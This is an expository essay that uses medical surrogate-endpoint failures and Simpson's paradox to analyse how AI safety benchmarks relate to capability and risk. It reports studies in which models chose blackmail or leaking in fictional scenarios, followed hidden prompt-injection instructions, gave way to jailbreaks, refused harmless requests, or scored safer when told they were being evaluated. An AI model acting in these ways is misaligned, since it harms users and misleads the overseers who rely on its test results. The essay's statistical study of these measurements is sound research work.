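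*Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that the drugs suppressed the extra beats, and that irregular rhythms and episodes of poor blood supply were about as frequent with the drugs as without them but were more often fatal. A follow-up trial of another drug, ethmozine, also ended early because of additional deaths and cardiac arrests.

Doctors later applied the result to patients unlike those in the trial. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* objects that guidelines extended the warning to other drugs of the same class and to other heart diseases without relevant data. It notes that doctors had reopened the coronary arteries of 19 per cent of the CAST patients and performed bypass surgery on another 19 per cent, and it links the additional deaths to the poor blood supply and scarring that remained. The objection to the guidelines is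 reasonable, but extra beats still failed as a surrogate in the patients CAST did study, and doctors had most wanted to use the surrogate for those patients.

### The surrogate paradox

CAST is the standard example of the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the surrogate, a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, and the treatment nevertheless makes the outcome worse. An invented trial with 2,000 patients shows how this is possible:

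| | Frequent extra beats | Few extra beats | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drug | 32 of 800 died (4%) | 2 of 200 died (1%) | 34 of 1,000 died (3.4%) |
| Drug | 24 of 200 died (12%) | 56 of 800 died (7%) | 80 of 1,000 died (8%) |

The drug reduces the share of patients with frequent extra beats from 80 to 20 per cent. Among both treated and untreated patients, those with few extra beats are less likely to die. A doctor who knew only the death rates for untreated patients would expect the drug to reduce deaths to .2 × 4 + .8 × 1 = 1.6 per cent. Instead, 8 per cent of treated patients die, because the drug is toxic in a way that the count of extra beats doesn't reflect.

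Besides having a toxic side effect, a drug can improve a surrogate without improving the outcome because the two are related only through a confounder. For example, a large heart scar may cause both extra beats and death. A drug that suppresses the beats leaves the scar and its risk of death in place, so even slight toxicity makes the drug's net effect harmful.

The drug may also help some patients and harm others. Suppose it suppresses harmless extra beats in 60 patients and provokes dangerous ones in 20 others. Fewer patients then have extra beats, but more die. The average count would be misleading even if all of the drug's harm came through extra beats.

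### Prentice's criterion

In 1989, the year in which CAST's investigators stopped giving encainide and flecainide, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict definition of a surrogate. A test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. His main condition for this is

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

where Z is the treatment, S the surrogate and T the true outcome. Once we know a patient's surrogate value, knowing which treatment the patient received must tell us nothing more about the outcome. The surrogate must also be informative about the outcome. If the condition holds, the outcome under each treatment follows from

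P(T | Z) = Σ P(T | S)·P(S | Z)

This calculation gave 1.6 per cent in the invented trial. It failed because, among patients with few extra beats, 7 per cent of those who took the drug died, compared with 1 per cent of those who did not, a difference that Prentice's condition rules out.

The condition is hard to use. Confirming it requires showing that the treatment has no remaining effect at a given surrogate value, and a small trial may miss an effect that exists. The comparison also groups patients by something that happened after treatment, which can create or hide a difference if another factor, such as scar size, influences both the surrogate and the outcome.

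A more basic limitation is that the condition is specific to each treatment. A surrogate can satisfy it for one drug and fail it for another with a different side effect. Checking it for a new drug requires data on the true outcome under that drug, which researchers had hoped to avoid collecting.

### Patients and trials as separate levels

Marc Buyse, Geert Molenberghs and colleagues proposed a different approach in 2000, using many randomised trials together. In trial i, a patient's surrogate S and true outcome T are

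S = aᵢ + αᵢ·Z + e_S

T = bᵢ + βᵢ·Z + e_T

where Z is 1 for treated patients and 0 for the others. The treatment changes the surrogate by αᵢ and the outcome by βᵢ, and e_S and e_T are the patient's own departures from what the trial and treatment would predict.

The individual-level association is the correlation between e_S and e_T, which is high if patients whose surrogate is better than expected also have a better outcome than expected. The trial-level association measures how well αᵢ predicts βᵢ across trials, and is high if treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more. Researchers usually report both as R², the share of variance explained.

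Suppose the treatments in four trials lower a blood measurement by 5, 10, 15 and 20 points and prevent 6, 2, 8 and 4 deaths per 1,000 patients, respectively. The correlation between the two effects across trials is zero. Within every trial, patients with low readings might still be far more likely to survive, so a doctor could use the measurement to identify patients in danger but not to choose between the treatments.

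A single blood pressure reading is noisy and may predict one patient's stroke poorly. But the noise averages out over thousands of patients, so a treatment's average effect on blood pressure could still predict its effect on strokes well.

The trial-level association is a correlation across groups, as Robinson's was, but here the relation between groups is the relevant one. Each point is the result of an experiment that changed the treatment. However, trials are not randomly assigned to have large or small effects on the surrogate, so those with large effects may differ from the others in their patients or drugs. If earlier heart drugs had reduced both extra heartbeats and deaths, the trial-level association would have looked excellent, and flecainide could still have killed patients in CAST.

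### Acting on a proxy

Even when a proxy correlates with the outcome both across people and within each person over time, changing the proxy may not change the outcome. Patients with worse infections tend to have higher thermometer readings, and one patient's reading rises as the infection gets worse. Dipping the thermometer in cold water lowers the reading but does nothing for the infection. An antibiotic may also lower the reading, by curing the infection.

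An association between a proxy and an outcome at one level does not establish an association at another level, and neither establishes what changing the proxy will do. A developer could raise one model's refusal score by several methods and check whether the methods that raised it most also reduced harmful actions most, as Buyse and Molenberghs compare treatment effects across trials.

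## Correlations across panels of AI models

Medical researchers need many large trials to check whether a surrogate's response to treatment predicts the patients' outcome. Machine-learning researchers can collect cases more easily, by training thousands of small neural networks or by running a test on dozens of published language models. They often judge a measure by its correlation with an outcome across all these models. Some of the most careful work of this kind studied image classifiers and used accuracy, rather than harm, as the outcome.

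### Measures of generalisation

An image classifier usually has a higher error rate on new images than on its training images, and the difference is called the generalisation gap. Theorists have proposed many measures meant to predict this gap from the trained network, without any new images. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) compared about 40 of them.

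They varied seven hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the number of layers (the depth) or the learning rate. Each had three possible values, and they trained a network with each of the 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations. They then calculated Kendall's rank correlation between each measure and the gap. This is the share of pairs of networks that the two quantities rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A correlation of 0.40 means that they rank about 70 per cent of pairs in the same order.

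Jiang and colleagues also sorted the networks into groups of three that differed in only one hyperparameter, calculated the correlation within each group, and averaged the results. The table gives some of their figures. A positive correlation means that higher values of the measure go with a larger gap, as intended.

| Measure | All networks | Only learning rate varies | Only depth varies | Only dropout varies |
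|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness | 0.400 | 0.716 | 0.816 | −0.359 |
| Sharpness, scaled to the size of each weight | 0.484 | 0.762 | 0.824 | 0.148 |
| Inverse margin | 0.124 | 0.234 | 0.758 | −0.593 |
| Distance from starting weights | −0.263 | −0.718 | 0.526 | −0.833 |

A network is sharp if small changes to its weights spoil its performance on the training images. Its margin is how far the score for the correct class exceeds the highest score for a wrong one. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training, which usually reduces the generalization gap.

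Across all 2,187 networks, sharper ones tended to have larger generalization gaps, but among networks that differed only in dropout, sharper ones tended to have smaller gaps. A researcher who relied on the overall correlation to choose the amount of dropout by sharpness would usually choose badly. Among networks that differed only in learning rate, the correlation was strongly positive, so the sign within a group depends on which setting varies.

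Jiang and colleagues also imagined a measure that reflects only a network's depth and is otherwise random. In their data, it would have an overall correlation of 0.362, close to that of sharpness, but an average correlation of only 0.11 when one hyperparameter varies at a time. Even the second figure does not establish causation because, as they point out, changing a hyperparameter may affect both the measure and the generalization gap without either affecting the other.

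### Averages and worst cases

*NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (2020) describes a contest to predict generalisation, which adopted this method. The contest's first scoring rule correlated each entrant's measure with the generalisation gap among networks that differed in a single hyperparameter.

*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) argues against averaging the results, because a measure that is right about most changes and always wrong about one can still have a good average. Dziugaite and colleagues compared pairs of settings that differed in one respect, such as two layers against three. For each setting they trained ten networks from different random starting points, which gave 100 pairs per comparison. Each of the 24 measures they tested predicted the wrong direction every time in at least one comparison.

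This standard is severe because a measure fails if it fails even one of many comparisons. Dziugaite and colleagues accept that a measure can be useful within limits, and most of the measures they tested correctly predicted the effect of more training data. They also left out comparisons in which the gap hardly changed. For network width, only 328 of 4,000 comparisons remained, so a correlation over all 4,000 would have reflected mostly noise.

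A measure can predict an outcome without affecting it, as the size of a linear classifier's weights can. The classifier multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and checks whether the total is above or below zero. Doubling all the weights therefore changes no prediction. With a standard training method, the size of the weights can still indicate how well the classifier will do, because both depend on how clearly the data separate into two classes. Shrinking all the weights by the same factor after training would not improve the classifier.

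The outcome in both studies was the generalisation gap. A group of networks that differ in only one setting resembles several versions of one model, except that each network was trained separately.

### A Simpson's paradox in the contest data

Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, analysed 96 of the contest's networks for one image task and 54 for another. The networks were sorted into subgroups of equal depth in which only training settings varied. The outcome was accuracy on test images.

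They compared two properties of the weights. A layer's weights form a matrix, and the eigenvalues calculated from it show how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions. Their "scale" measure is the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue, averaged over layers. Their "shape" measure is an exponent that describes how quickly large eigenvalues become rare. Two rival theories predict that more accurate networks have a smaller scale and a smaller shape exponent, respectively. For the 54 networks of the second task, the trends were as follows:

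| As accuracy increases | Theory | Networks of equal depth | All 54 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | falls | rises | falls |
| Shape exponent | falls | falls | rises |

The trends for both measures reverse when the data are split into subgroups, so the pooled data support the theory of scale and contradict the theory of shape, while the subgroups do the opposite. Martin and Mahoney call this a Simpson's paradox and believe they were the first to apply the idea in this field. The paradox appeared in one of the two sets of networks. In the other, the 96 networks of the first task, the pooled trends had the same direction as those in the subgroups.

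Some of the fitted trends were poor, and Martin and Mahoney allow one possible exception for the scale measure, in a subgroup they consider overtrained. They had also developed the theory of shape, so they had an interest in finding the subgroups more informative. But they conclude that scale was good at predicting the effect of large changes such as depth, while shape was better for tuning a network whose depth is fixed. As with Lindley and Novick's plants, the right figure depends on what its user plans to change.

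### How Ren and colleagues measured capability

Training thousands of controlled variants of a language model is too expensive, so safety researchers mostly study models that developers have already released. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) examined whether safety benchmarks measure anything other than general capability. It used 27 base models, which are trained only to predict text, and 26 chat models, which are trained further to follow instructions.

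The capability score combines each model's results on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and language. Every benchmark was first rescaled to an average of zero and a variance of one. The score is the weighted sum of the 12 rescaled results that varies most between models, calculated using principal component analysis. It captured 70.8 per cent of the variance among chat models and 78.3 per cent among base models. Scores for chat models ranged at least from −7.56, for a model with half a billion weights, to 4.85, for Mixtral 8x22B.

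A safety benchmark's capability correlation is the Spearman correlation between these capability scores and the models' scores on the benchmark, where higher benchmark scores mean safer. Ren and colleagues also correlated each benchmark's scores with training compute, which they knew or could estimate for 21 of the 26 chat models.

For benchmarks of "alignment", meaning how well a model does what people want, the results were:

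| Benchmark | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training computation |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.787 | 0.798 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.621 | 0.615 |

MT-Bench uses a language model to grade answers to 80 conversational questions, and Chatbot Arena ranks models by users' votes. Ren and colleagues count correlations below 0.40 as low, and they describe both alignment correlations as high even by the standard of capability benchmarks. Capability benchmarks correlate with one another at 0.675 on average, and only MT-Bench's correlation is above that. Chatbot Arena's is slightly below it, at 0.621.

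They also found high correlations for many other safety benchmarks, and concluded that intuition is a poor guide to which benchmarks will have them. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) later compared more types of benchmark on 53 models. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with others of their own type. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability was strongly negative, so more capable models tended to do worse. Tests of refusal were an exception to the general pattern.

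### What the capability correlation is for

Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark also report its correlation with capability. They are concerned about "safetywashing", in which a developer presents an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety. If a benchmark's scores generally rise with capability, a new model's higher score is weak evidence that its developer did anything specifically to improve safety. They add that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good. Random scores would also have a low correlation with capability.

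None of this requires a risk outcome, and the capability correlations do not include one. They relate a safety benchmark to capability, so they cannot show whether models that do well on the benchmark cause less harm. They also use one score per model, so they contain no data on how any single model changes. Yet Ren and colleagues write that merely improving capabilities, for example with a larger model and more training data, can raise many safety scores. This claim about the effect of a developer's changes goes beyond a comparison of 26 finished models.

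### Newer models and more safety work

Release date could confound the correlation. Newer models are generally more capable, and their developers may also have done more safety work on them. Safety scores would then rise with capability across the panel even if capability had no effect on safety.

Two analyses by Ren and colleagues partly answer this objection. The first covers base models, which have not had the later training in which developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests. Capability and MT-Bench scores still have a correlation of 0.642 among these models, which suggests that differences in later training do not produce the whole correlation. The second analysis, the correlation with training computation, is weaker evidence because newer models have usually had more computation too. MT-Bench also mainly tests helpfulness, so the answer may not apply to tests of harmful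 behaviour.

A wide spread of release dates can raise correlations between benchmarks. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes rank correlations between capability benchmarks, with a median of 0.73, and warns that the range of models included strongly affects them. One of its measures covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank models so far apart in the same order. Another benchmark covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking can differ more from the others.

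Robinson's equation, with release years in place of areas, shows how large this effect can be. Suppose release year accounts for 80 per cent of the variance in both benchmarks, the yearly averages correlate perfectly, and the correlation among models released in the same year is 0.2. The correlation over all years is then 0.80 × 1 + 0.20 × 0.2 = 0.84. A purchaser choosing between this year's models needs the within-year correlation of 0.2.

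Some of Epoch's correlations were also calculated from as few as five models. Epoch's analysis included no risk outcome and no within-model data because it was meant to justify combining the benchmarks into a single capability index.

Desai and colleagues repeated their analyses separately on 27 models released before October 2024 and 26 released after it, and report that their findings held in both groups. This makes it less likely that the findings came only from mixing old and new models, although each group still contains models of very different sizes.

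### An apparent trade-off among seven models

The July 2026 audit by Wang and colleagues used four safety benchmarks for agents, which are models that act through software tools. Enough models completed three of the four for their rankings to be compared across benchmarks. In R-Judge, the model judges which of 571 records of an agent's actions are unsafe. InjecAgent tests whether a model follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in a tool's output. AgentHarm tests how much of a set of harmful multi-step tasks the model completes, and completing less gives a higher safety score.

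Across 18 models, the audit found almost no Spearman correlation (+0.02) between correctly recognising harmless records in R-Judge and safety on AgentHarm. With only seven models, the correlation was −0.64, which seemed to reveal a trade-off. A plausible explanation would have been that cautious models both refuse harmful tasks and misjudge harmless records as unsafe.

Chance alone could have produced the first result. For two unrelated rankings of n models, Spearman's correlation has a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.41 for seven models and 0.24 for 18. By chance, seven models would give a correlation at least as far from zero as −0.64 about one time in eight. When Wang and colleagues drew random seven-model subsets from their 18 models, a quarter of the subsets gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

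The larger panel does not establish that the true correlation is zero. Leaving out one developer's models at a time gave estimates ranging from −0.22 to +0.39. Another correlation in the audit, between general knowledge and the recognition of harmless records, fell from 0.85 among the first nine models to 0.16 among 20.

The disagreement between the benchmarks is clearer than any of these correlations. Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm safety score of the 18 models, 0.89, but it recognised only 4 per cent of R-Judge's harmless records as harmless. AgentHarm also counts a failed attempt as safe, so a model can score well because it is incompetent. On R-Judge's main score, a model that always answered "unsafe" would get 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models tested, without distinguishing harmless records from unsafe ones.

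### Safety scores against outside tests

Wang and colleagues next compared the benchmarks with risk outcomes from separate tests of behaviour. For misalignment, they recorded how often each model chose blackmail or leaking in 100 decisions in fictional scenarios. The share ranged from 1 per cent for o3-mini to 85 per cent for Mistral-Large. For jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, they recorded how safely each model responded to 50 forbidden requests under each of three known tricks.

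The strongest correlation was between AgentHarm and jailbreak safety. After adjustment for general knowledge, it was +0.72 across 19 models, with a 95 per cent interval of +0.17 to +0.97 based on resampling developers. But both tests measure whether a model helps with harmful requests, so the result is weak evidence about other risks. AgentHarm's adjusted correlation with misalignment safety was only +0.13. Two models had no valid AgentHarm result. If both had scored as very safe, the correlation with jailbreak safety would have fallen to +0.46 and its interval would have included zero.

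Across the same 20 models, general knowledge, measured as the average of two standard tests, correlated +0.60 with success at customer-service tasks and −0.41 with misalignment safety. More knowledgeable models tended to do better at the tasks but also to choose blackmail or leaking more often. The difference between the two correlations held up when Wang and colleagues left out any single model or developer, but they had tested it only on the original panel.

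### From 21 models to 40

They therefore added newer models and recalculated the relation between knowledge and misalignment safety. They did not repeat the customer-service tests, so they could not check whether the contrast between the two outcomes persisted.

| Models | Number | Correlation of knowledge with misalignment safety |
|---|---|---|
| Original panel | 21 | −0.45 |
| First addition | 6 | +0.54 |
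| Second addition | 13 | +0.01 |
| All new models | 19 | +0.07 |
| Old and new together | 40 | −0.16 |

In the original panel, more knowledgeable models appear to be more dangerous in this respect, but the new models suggest no relation. Before the second addition, Wang and colleagues predicted that the combined correlation would fall between −0.20 and +0.25 and that its interval would exclude the original value. The correlation did fall in that range, but its interval, −0.54 to +0.22, included the original value.

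The evidence is too weak to conclude that developers had fixed a problem in newer models. If there were no true relation in either group, the difference of 0.52 between old and new models would have a standard error of about 0.33, so chance would produce a difference this large about one time in nine. Wang and colleagues' interval for the change from the original to the combined panel, −0.25 to +0.78, also includes zero. They found that a different mix of developers could not explain the change by itself, and they do not claim that a new generation of models explains it.

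The audit is a preprint and describes all of its analyses as exploratory. The researchers wrote down their plans before each stage, but they had already seen the results of the previous stages, and nobody else can verify the dates of their notes. The instability matters more here than any particular value. Someone who used the 21 models to forecast the next 19 would have expected a clear negative relation and found almost none.

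### Correlations within one developer

The audit also gives the relation between knowledge and safety among models from the same developer, for the six developers with at least four models:

| Developer | Jailbreak safety | Misalignment safety | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | −0.40 | −1.00 | 4 |
| Qwen | +0.80 | −0.90 | 5 |
| Google | −0.40 | −0.60 | 4 |
| Meta | −0.40 | −0.40 | 4 |
| OpenAI | +0.64 | +0.59 | 8 |
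| Anthropic | +0.67 | +0.71 | 5 |
| Weighted average | +0.26 | −0.14 | |

The signs differ between developers, and for Qwen they differ between the two outcomes. Any single row is weak evidence. With only four models, two unrelated rankings are in exactly the same or exactly the opposite order one time in twelve, so Mistral's −1.00 could be due to chance. Across developers, the misalignment correlations vary somewhat more than expected by chance, but not enough to be sure that developers really differ.

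Developers seem to differ in how safe their models are at a given level of knowledge. o3-mini, Grok-4.3 and DeepSeek-V3 had similar knowledge scores, but their misalignment safety scores were 0.99, 0.70 and 0.19. Wang and colleagues do not conclude that the developer causes the difference, because their knowledge tests don't measure other abilities, such as planning and using tools.

A correlation across one developer's models is more relevant to that developer's decision than a correlation across the whole panel, because company-wide spending and methods vary less. But each point is still a different model. Wang and colleagues ran each model once on each benchmark, and used the scores on individual items only to check how consistent the benchmarks were. They note on one graph that the lines between the old and new results connect estimates for panels and don't show how individual models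 changed.

### Whether safety benchmarks agree

Benchmarks that measure the same kind of safety should rank models similarly. Desai and colleagues tested this with 48 benchmarks, the usable ones from a set of 39 safety and 17 capability benchmarks. They grouped the benchmarks by what their creators intended them to measure, such as bias or reasoning.

Capability benchmarks with the same aim agreed well, but often no better than they agreed with capability benchmarks that had a different aim. Safety benchmarks with the same aim often agreed only weakly. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many correlations were close to zero or negative. Benchmarks graded by a language model tended to agree, and sharing this grading method predicted agreement better than sharing an aim did. A correlation between a proxy and a risk outcome could therefore come partly from using the same kind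 of grader for both.

A benchmark's name can also be misleading. BBQ, which developers often use as their only test of social bias, includes questions such as which of two people is strong when the text does not contain the answer. Its accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. A model may get such a question wrong because it is biased or because it reasons badly, and the score does not distinguish the two.

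Weak agreement does not prove that the benchmarks are bad. Desai and colleagues point out that safety may consist of many separate properties that need not go together. If so, we could infer little about other kinds of harm from a correlation between one safety test and one kind of harm.

A larger panel gives similar results. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected answers from 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. Two of the four authors work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates a test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. The probability that model m gives the safe answer to item j is

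P = 1 / (1 + e^(−aⱼ(θₘ − bⱼ)))

where θₘ is the model's ability, bⱼ is the item's difficulty and aⱼ is how sharply the item separates weaker from stronger models. If ability equals difficulty, the probability is one half. "Ability" here only means a tendency to give the answers that a benchmark rewards.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated a separate ability for each benchmark and examined how these abilities varied together across the 134 models with complete scores. A single factor accounted for only 47 per cent of the variance. Three factors, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, accounted for 77 per cent. Truthfulness and refusal strictness were almost uncorrelated, with a correlation of 0.01.

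Two benchmarks of harmful requests, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, correlated 0.89 with each other. Both correlated between −0.67 and −0.77 with OR-Bench-Hard, which gives models higher scores for answering harmless requests that sound dangerous. Models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse these harmless ones more often. Desai and colleagues found the same strong negative correlation in their own panel, so it is much better supported than the correlations that changed as Wang and colleagues added models.

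The correlation between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones is still a correlation between models. A model can surely raise its average safety score by refusing indiscriminately, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues write, but the panel does not show that every method of making a model refuse more harmful requests also makes it refuse more harmless ones. A developer might use training examples that teach the model to tell the two apart.

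Neither study included a risk outcome separate from the benchmarks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that reproducing a benchmark's score with fewer questions does not show that the benchmark predicts safety in use. Both studies have scores for individual prompts, and Desai and colleagues have published theirs. These scores could show which prompts a particular model handles badly. But to correlate a proxy with a risk outcome across prompts, researchers would need to measure both on the same prompts, and each of these prompts belongs to only one benchmark.

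Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also studied changes within individual models, but their aim was to detect models that behave differently during a test. They told some models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. When the instruction applied to every item, a model's estimated ability on HarmBench rose by a median of 1.69 units. For an item with a = 1, this would raise the probability of refusal from 50 to 84 per cent. The models' weights had not changed, and the instruction would be absent in ordinary use, so the higher score would misrepresent how they normally behave.

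## When a leaderboard correlation reverses inside a model

A little algebra shows what conditions the models in a panel must meet for the between-model and within-model relations to have opposite signs.

### The reversal condition

Let X_ij be the proxy score of unit i of model j, and Y_ij its risk. A unit could be one setting of the model, such as a particular reasoning length. The simplest assumption is that the same slope, b, applies inside every model:

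Y_ij = a_j + b·X_ij + error

If b is positive, each model becomes riskier as its proxy score rises. The baseline, a_j, contains everything about model j that bears on its risk and is the same for all of its units, such as its training data. Averaging over each model's units removes most of the error and leaves

Ȳ_j = a_j + b·X̄_j

The between-model slope is the covariance of Ȳ_j and X̄_j divided by the variance of X̄_j. Substituting the equation for Ȳ_j gives

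b_between = b + Cov(a_j, X̄_j) / Var(X̄_j)

Webster (2007), in *Bias magnification in ecologic studies*, derives this formula for epidemiology, with populations in place of models. The last term is the contextual effect. If b is positive, the between-model slope is negative when

Cov(a_j, X̄_j) < −b·Var(X̄_j)

Models with high proxy scores must therefore have low baselines, and the baselines must differ by enough to outweigh b. If b is negative, a reversal requires the covariance to be greater than −b·Var(X̄_j), so high-scoring models must have high baselines. A covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so a reversal requires a minimum spread in the baselines. If b = 0.5 and the mean proxy scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the baselines must have a standard deviation above 5.

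The pooled slope has a separate condition. A baseline is constant inside a model, so its covariance with the individual scores equals its covariance with the model averages. But the pooled slope divides this covariance by the total variance of the proxy:

b_pooled = b + Cov(a_j, X̄_j) / (V_between + V_within)

V_between is the variance of the model averages, and V_within is the average variance of the proxy inside a model. For a positive b, the pooled slope is negative only if the covariance is below −b·(V_between + V_within). This is harder to satisfy. As in the tuition example, the pooled slope is a weighted average of the other two:

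b_pooled = (V_between·b_between + V_within·b) / (V_between + V_within)

*Aggregation Distortion in Multilevel Mediation* (2026) shows that this kind of mixture is exact only if the between-group slope weights each group by its number of units. Leaderboards usually count each model once, which can change the sign of the slope. Suppose three models have mean proxy scores of 60, 70 and 80 and mean risks of 30, 20 and 34. If each model counts once, the slope is +0.2. If researchers run the first two models at ten settings each and the third at one, and weight each model by its number of settings, the slope is −0.52.

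Analysts can also mix the two slopes by accident. A common regression for grouped data gives each group its own baseline but assumes that the baselines are unrelated to the predictor. That assumption is false whenever the correlation reverses. Hamaker and Grasman (2015), in *To center or not to center?*, simulated 100 people with 20 measurements each, a within-person slope of 0.3 and a between-person slope of 1. This regression gave slopes from 0.32 to 0.49, depending on the amount of noise. When they first subtracted each person's average from the predictor, it gave 0.30.

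### Four models at three settings

In this invented example, researchers run four models at three settings each:

| Model | Proxy score at each setting | Risk at each setting | Mean proxy score | Mean risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56, 60, 64 | 38, 40, 42 | 60 | 40 |
| 2 | 66, 70, 74 | 28, 30, 32 | 70 | 30 |
| 3 | 76, 80, 84 | 18, 20, 22 | 80 | 20 |
| 4 | 86, 90, 94 | 8, 10, 12 | 90 | 10 |

The between-model correlation is −1, but the within-model correlation across settings is +1 in every model. The developer of model 3 might see from the averages that each extra proxy point goes with one point less risk. If the developer then switched from the middle setting to the third, raising the proxy score from 80 to 84, they would expect the risk to fall from 20 to 16, but it would rise to 22.

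Comparing the models at the same proxy score shows that the condition holds. Inside each model, risk rises by half a point per proxy point, so at a score of 75 the four models would have risks of 47.5, 32.5, 17.5 and 2.5. These baselines fall by 15 points from each model to the next, but the 10-point rise in the mean proxy score adds 5 points of risk, so the observed risk falls by 10. In the formula, the variance of the mean scores is 125 and their covariance with the baselines is −187.5, well below the threshold of −0.5 × 125 = −62.5. The between-model slope is therefore 0.5 − 187.5/125 = −1.

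The settings add a within-model variance of 10.7, so the covariance threshold for the pooled slope is −0.5 × 135.7 = −67.8. The covariance is below this threshold too. The pooled slope is −0.88 and the pooled correlation is about −0.91, so this is a case of Simpson's paradox.

The pooled result depends on how far apart the models are. In the next table, the four models are closer together in both proxy and risk, and the settings are unchanged.

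| Distance between neighbouring models | Between-model correlation | Within-model correlation | Pooled correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | −1 | +1 | −0.91 |
| 5 points | −1 | +1 | −0.69 |
| 2 points | −1 | +1 | +0.03 |
| 1 point | −1 | +1 | +0.60 |

For models d points apart, the covariance between models is −1.25d² and the covariance within them is +5.33. They cancel when d is about 2.07. When d is smaller, the pooled correlation is positive, while the leaderboard correlation is still −1.

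Pooling results from real models can also reverse a correlation. *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026) correlated a measure of similarity between African languages with how well a model trained on one language recognised names in another. The correlation was between +0.37 and +0.60 within each of three models but −0.18 when their results were pooled, because the model with the highest average similarity had the lowest average performance.

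### Close scores and unequal slopes

The leaderboard slope can become extreme when models have similar mean proxy scores but different baseline risks. If the mean proxy scores in the example were one point apart and the baseline risks still differed by 15 points, each model would have 14.5 points less risk than the one before it. The between-model slope would be −14.5 instead of −1, while the within-model slope would still be +0.5.

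Webster calls this effect bias magnification. The difference between the between-group slope and the within-group slope, b, equals the difference between the pooled slope and b, multiplied by the ratio of total variance to between-group variance. In one of his examples, an exposure raises the risk of disease by 20 percentage points in each of two groups. The pooled data give an increase of 28 points, and the line through the two group averages gives 220, which is impossible for a risk. The ratio was 25 because the groups had similar exposure (40 and 60 per cent). A leaderboard whose top models score within a few points of one another can have the same problem.

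So far b has been the same in every model. If it varies, the correlation between the averages can reverse even when all the models have the same risk at a proxy score of zero. In another of Webster's examples, exposure raises the risk from 10 to 20 per cent in one group and from 10 to 60 per cent in the other. Half of the first group and 40 per cent of the second are exposed, so the average risks are 15 and 30 per cent. The group with less exposure has the higher risk, so the line through the averages slopes downwards. With language models, this could happen if long reasoning is much more dangerous in some models than in others and the developers of those models use it less.

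### Different prompts for different models

A comparison of two models can also reverse with no slope involved, if the models face different prompts. Suppose testers sort prompts into mild and severe and record how often each model causes harm:

| | Mild prompts | Severe prompts | All 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 of 200 (1%) | 80 of 800 (10%) | 82 (8.2%) |
| Model B | 16 of 800 (2%) | 30 of 200 (15%) | 46 (4.6%) |

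Model A is safer than Model B on both kinds of prompt, but its overall harm rate is nearly twice as high because four-fifths of its prompts were severe. *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (2021) traces reversals like this to two ways of calculating the same metric. Averaging the rates for the two kinds of prompt gives 5.5 per cent for A and 8.5 per cent for B, while calculating a single rate across all prompts gives 8.2 per cent for A and 4.6 per cent for B.

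The reversal cannot happen when both models get the same mix of prompts, as the Berkeley arithmetic implies. If both get 200 mild and 800 severe prompts, A scores 8.2 per cent and B scores 12.4 per cent. If both get 800 mild and 200 severe prompts, A scores 2.8 per cent and B scores 4.6 per cent. A also does better than B on any other shared mix.

A fixed benchmark gives every model the same prompts, but other sources of data don't. Reports of harm from ordinary use depend on who uses each model and for what. Automated attackers often choose the next prompt based on the model's last answer, so a model that resists easy attacks will face harder ones. Even a fixed benchmark can end up scoring models on different mixes of prompts if it drops unusable answers. Wang and colleagues scored resistance to hidden instructions only on valid outputs, which made up 38.7 to 100 per cent of answers, depending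 on the model. They also calculated bounds by counting every invalid output first as safe and then as a successful attack. For the model with the fewest valid outputs, these bounds are 61 percentage points apart.

Even when all models are tested on the same mix of prompts, their ranking can depend on that mix if one model is better on some prompts and another on others. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) compared models by how often users preferred their answers. None of the eight Claude models in the data ranked in the top 20 overall, but three were in the top five for data processing and analysis. Prompts that needed such careful work were rare, so strength on them hardly affected the overall ranking. Similarly, handling severe prompts well would barely raise a model's score on a safety benchmark that contains few of them.

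Even when the mix of prompts stays the same, an overall score can hide harm confined to one class of prompts. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) tested whether training that targets one social bias has side effects on others. The overall figures showed none, but in ambiguous contexts the results got significantly worse for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability. The paper describes this as Simpson's paradox, but if the models answered the same questions before and after training, a change in the mix cannot explain it. The losses must then have been offset by gains elsewhere or diluted by questions on which little changed.

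### Why baselines go with proxy scores

A leaderboard correlation can reverse inside a model only if the models' baseline risk varies systematically with the proxy. Developers' safety effort, model capability and release date could each cause this variation. Whether an analyst should adjust for these factors depends on how they are related to the proxy.

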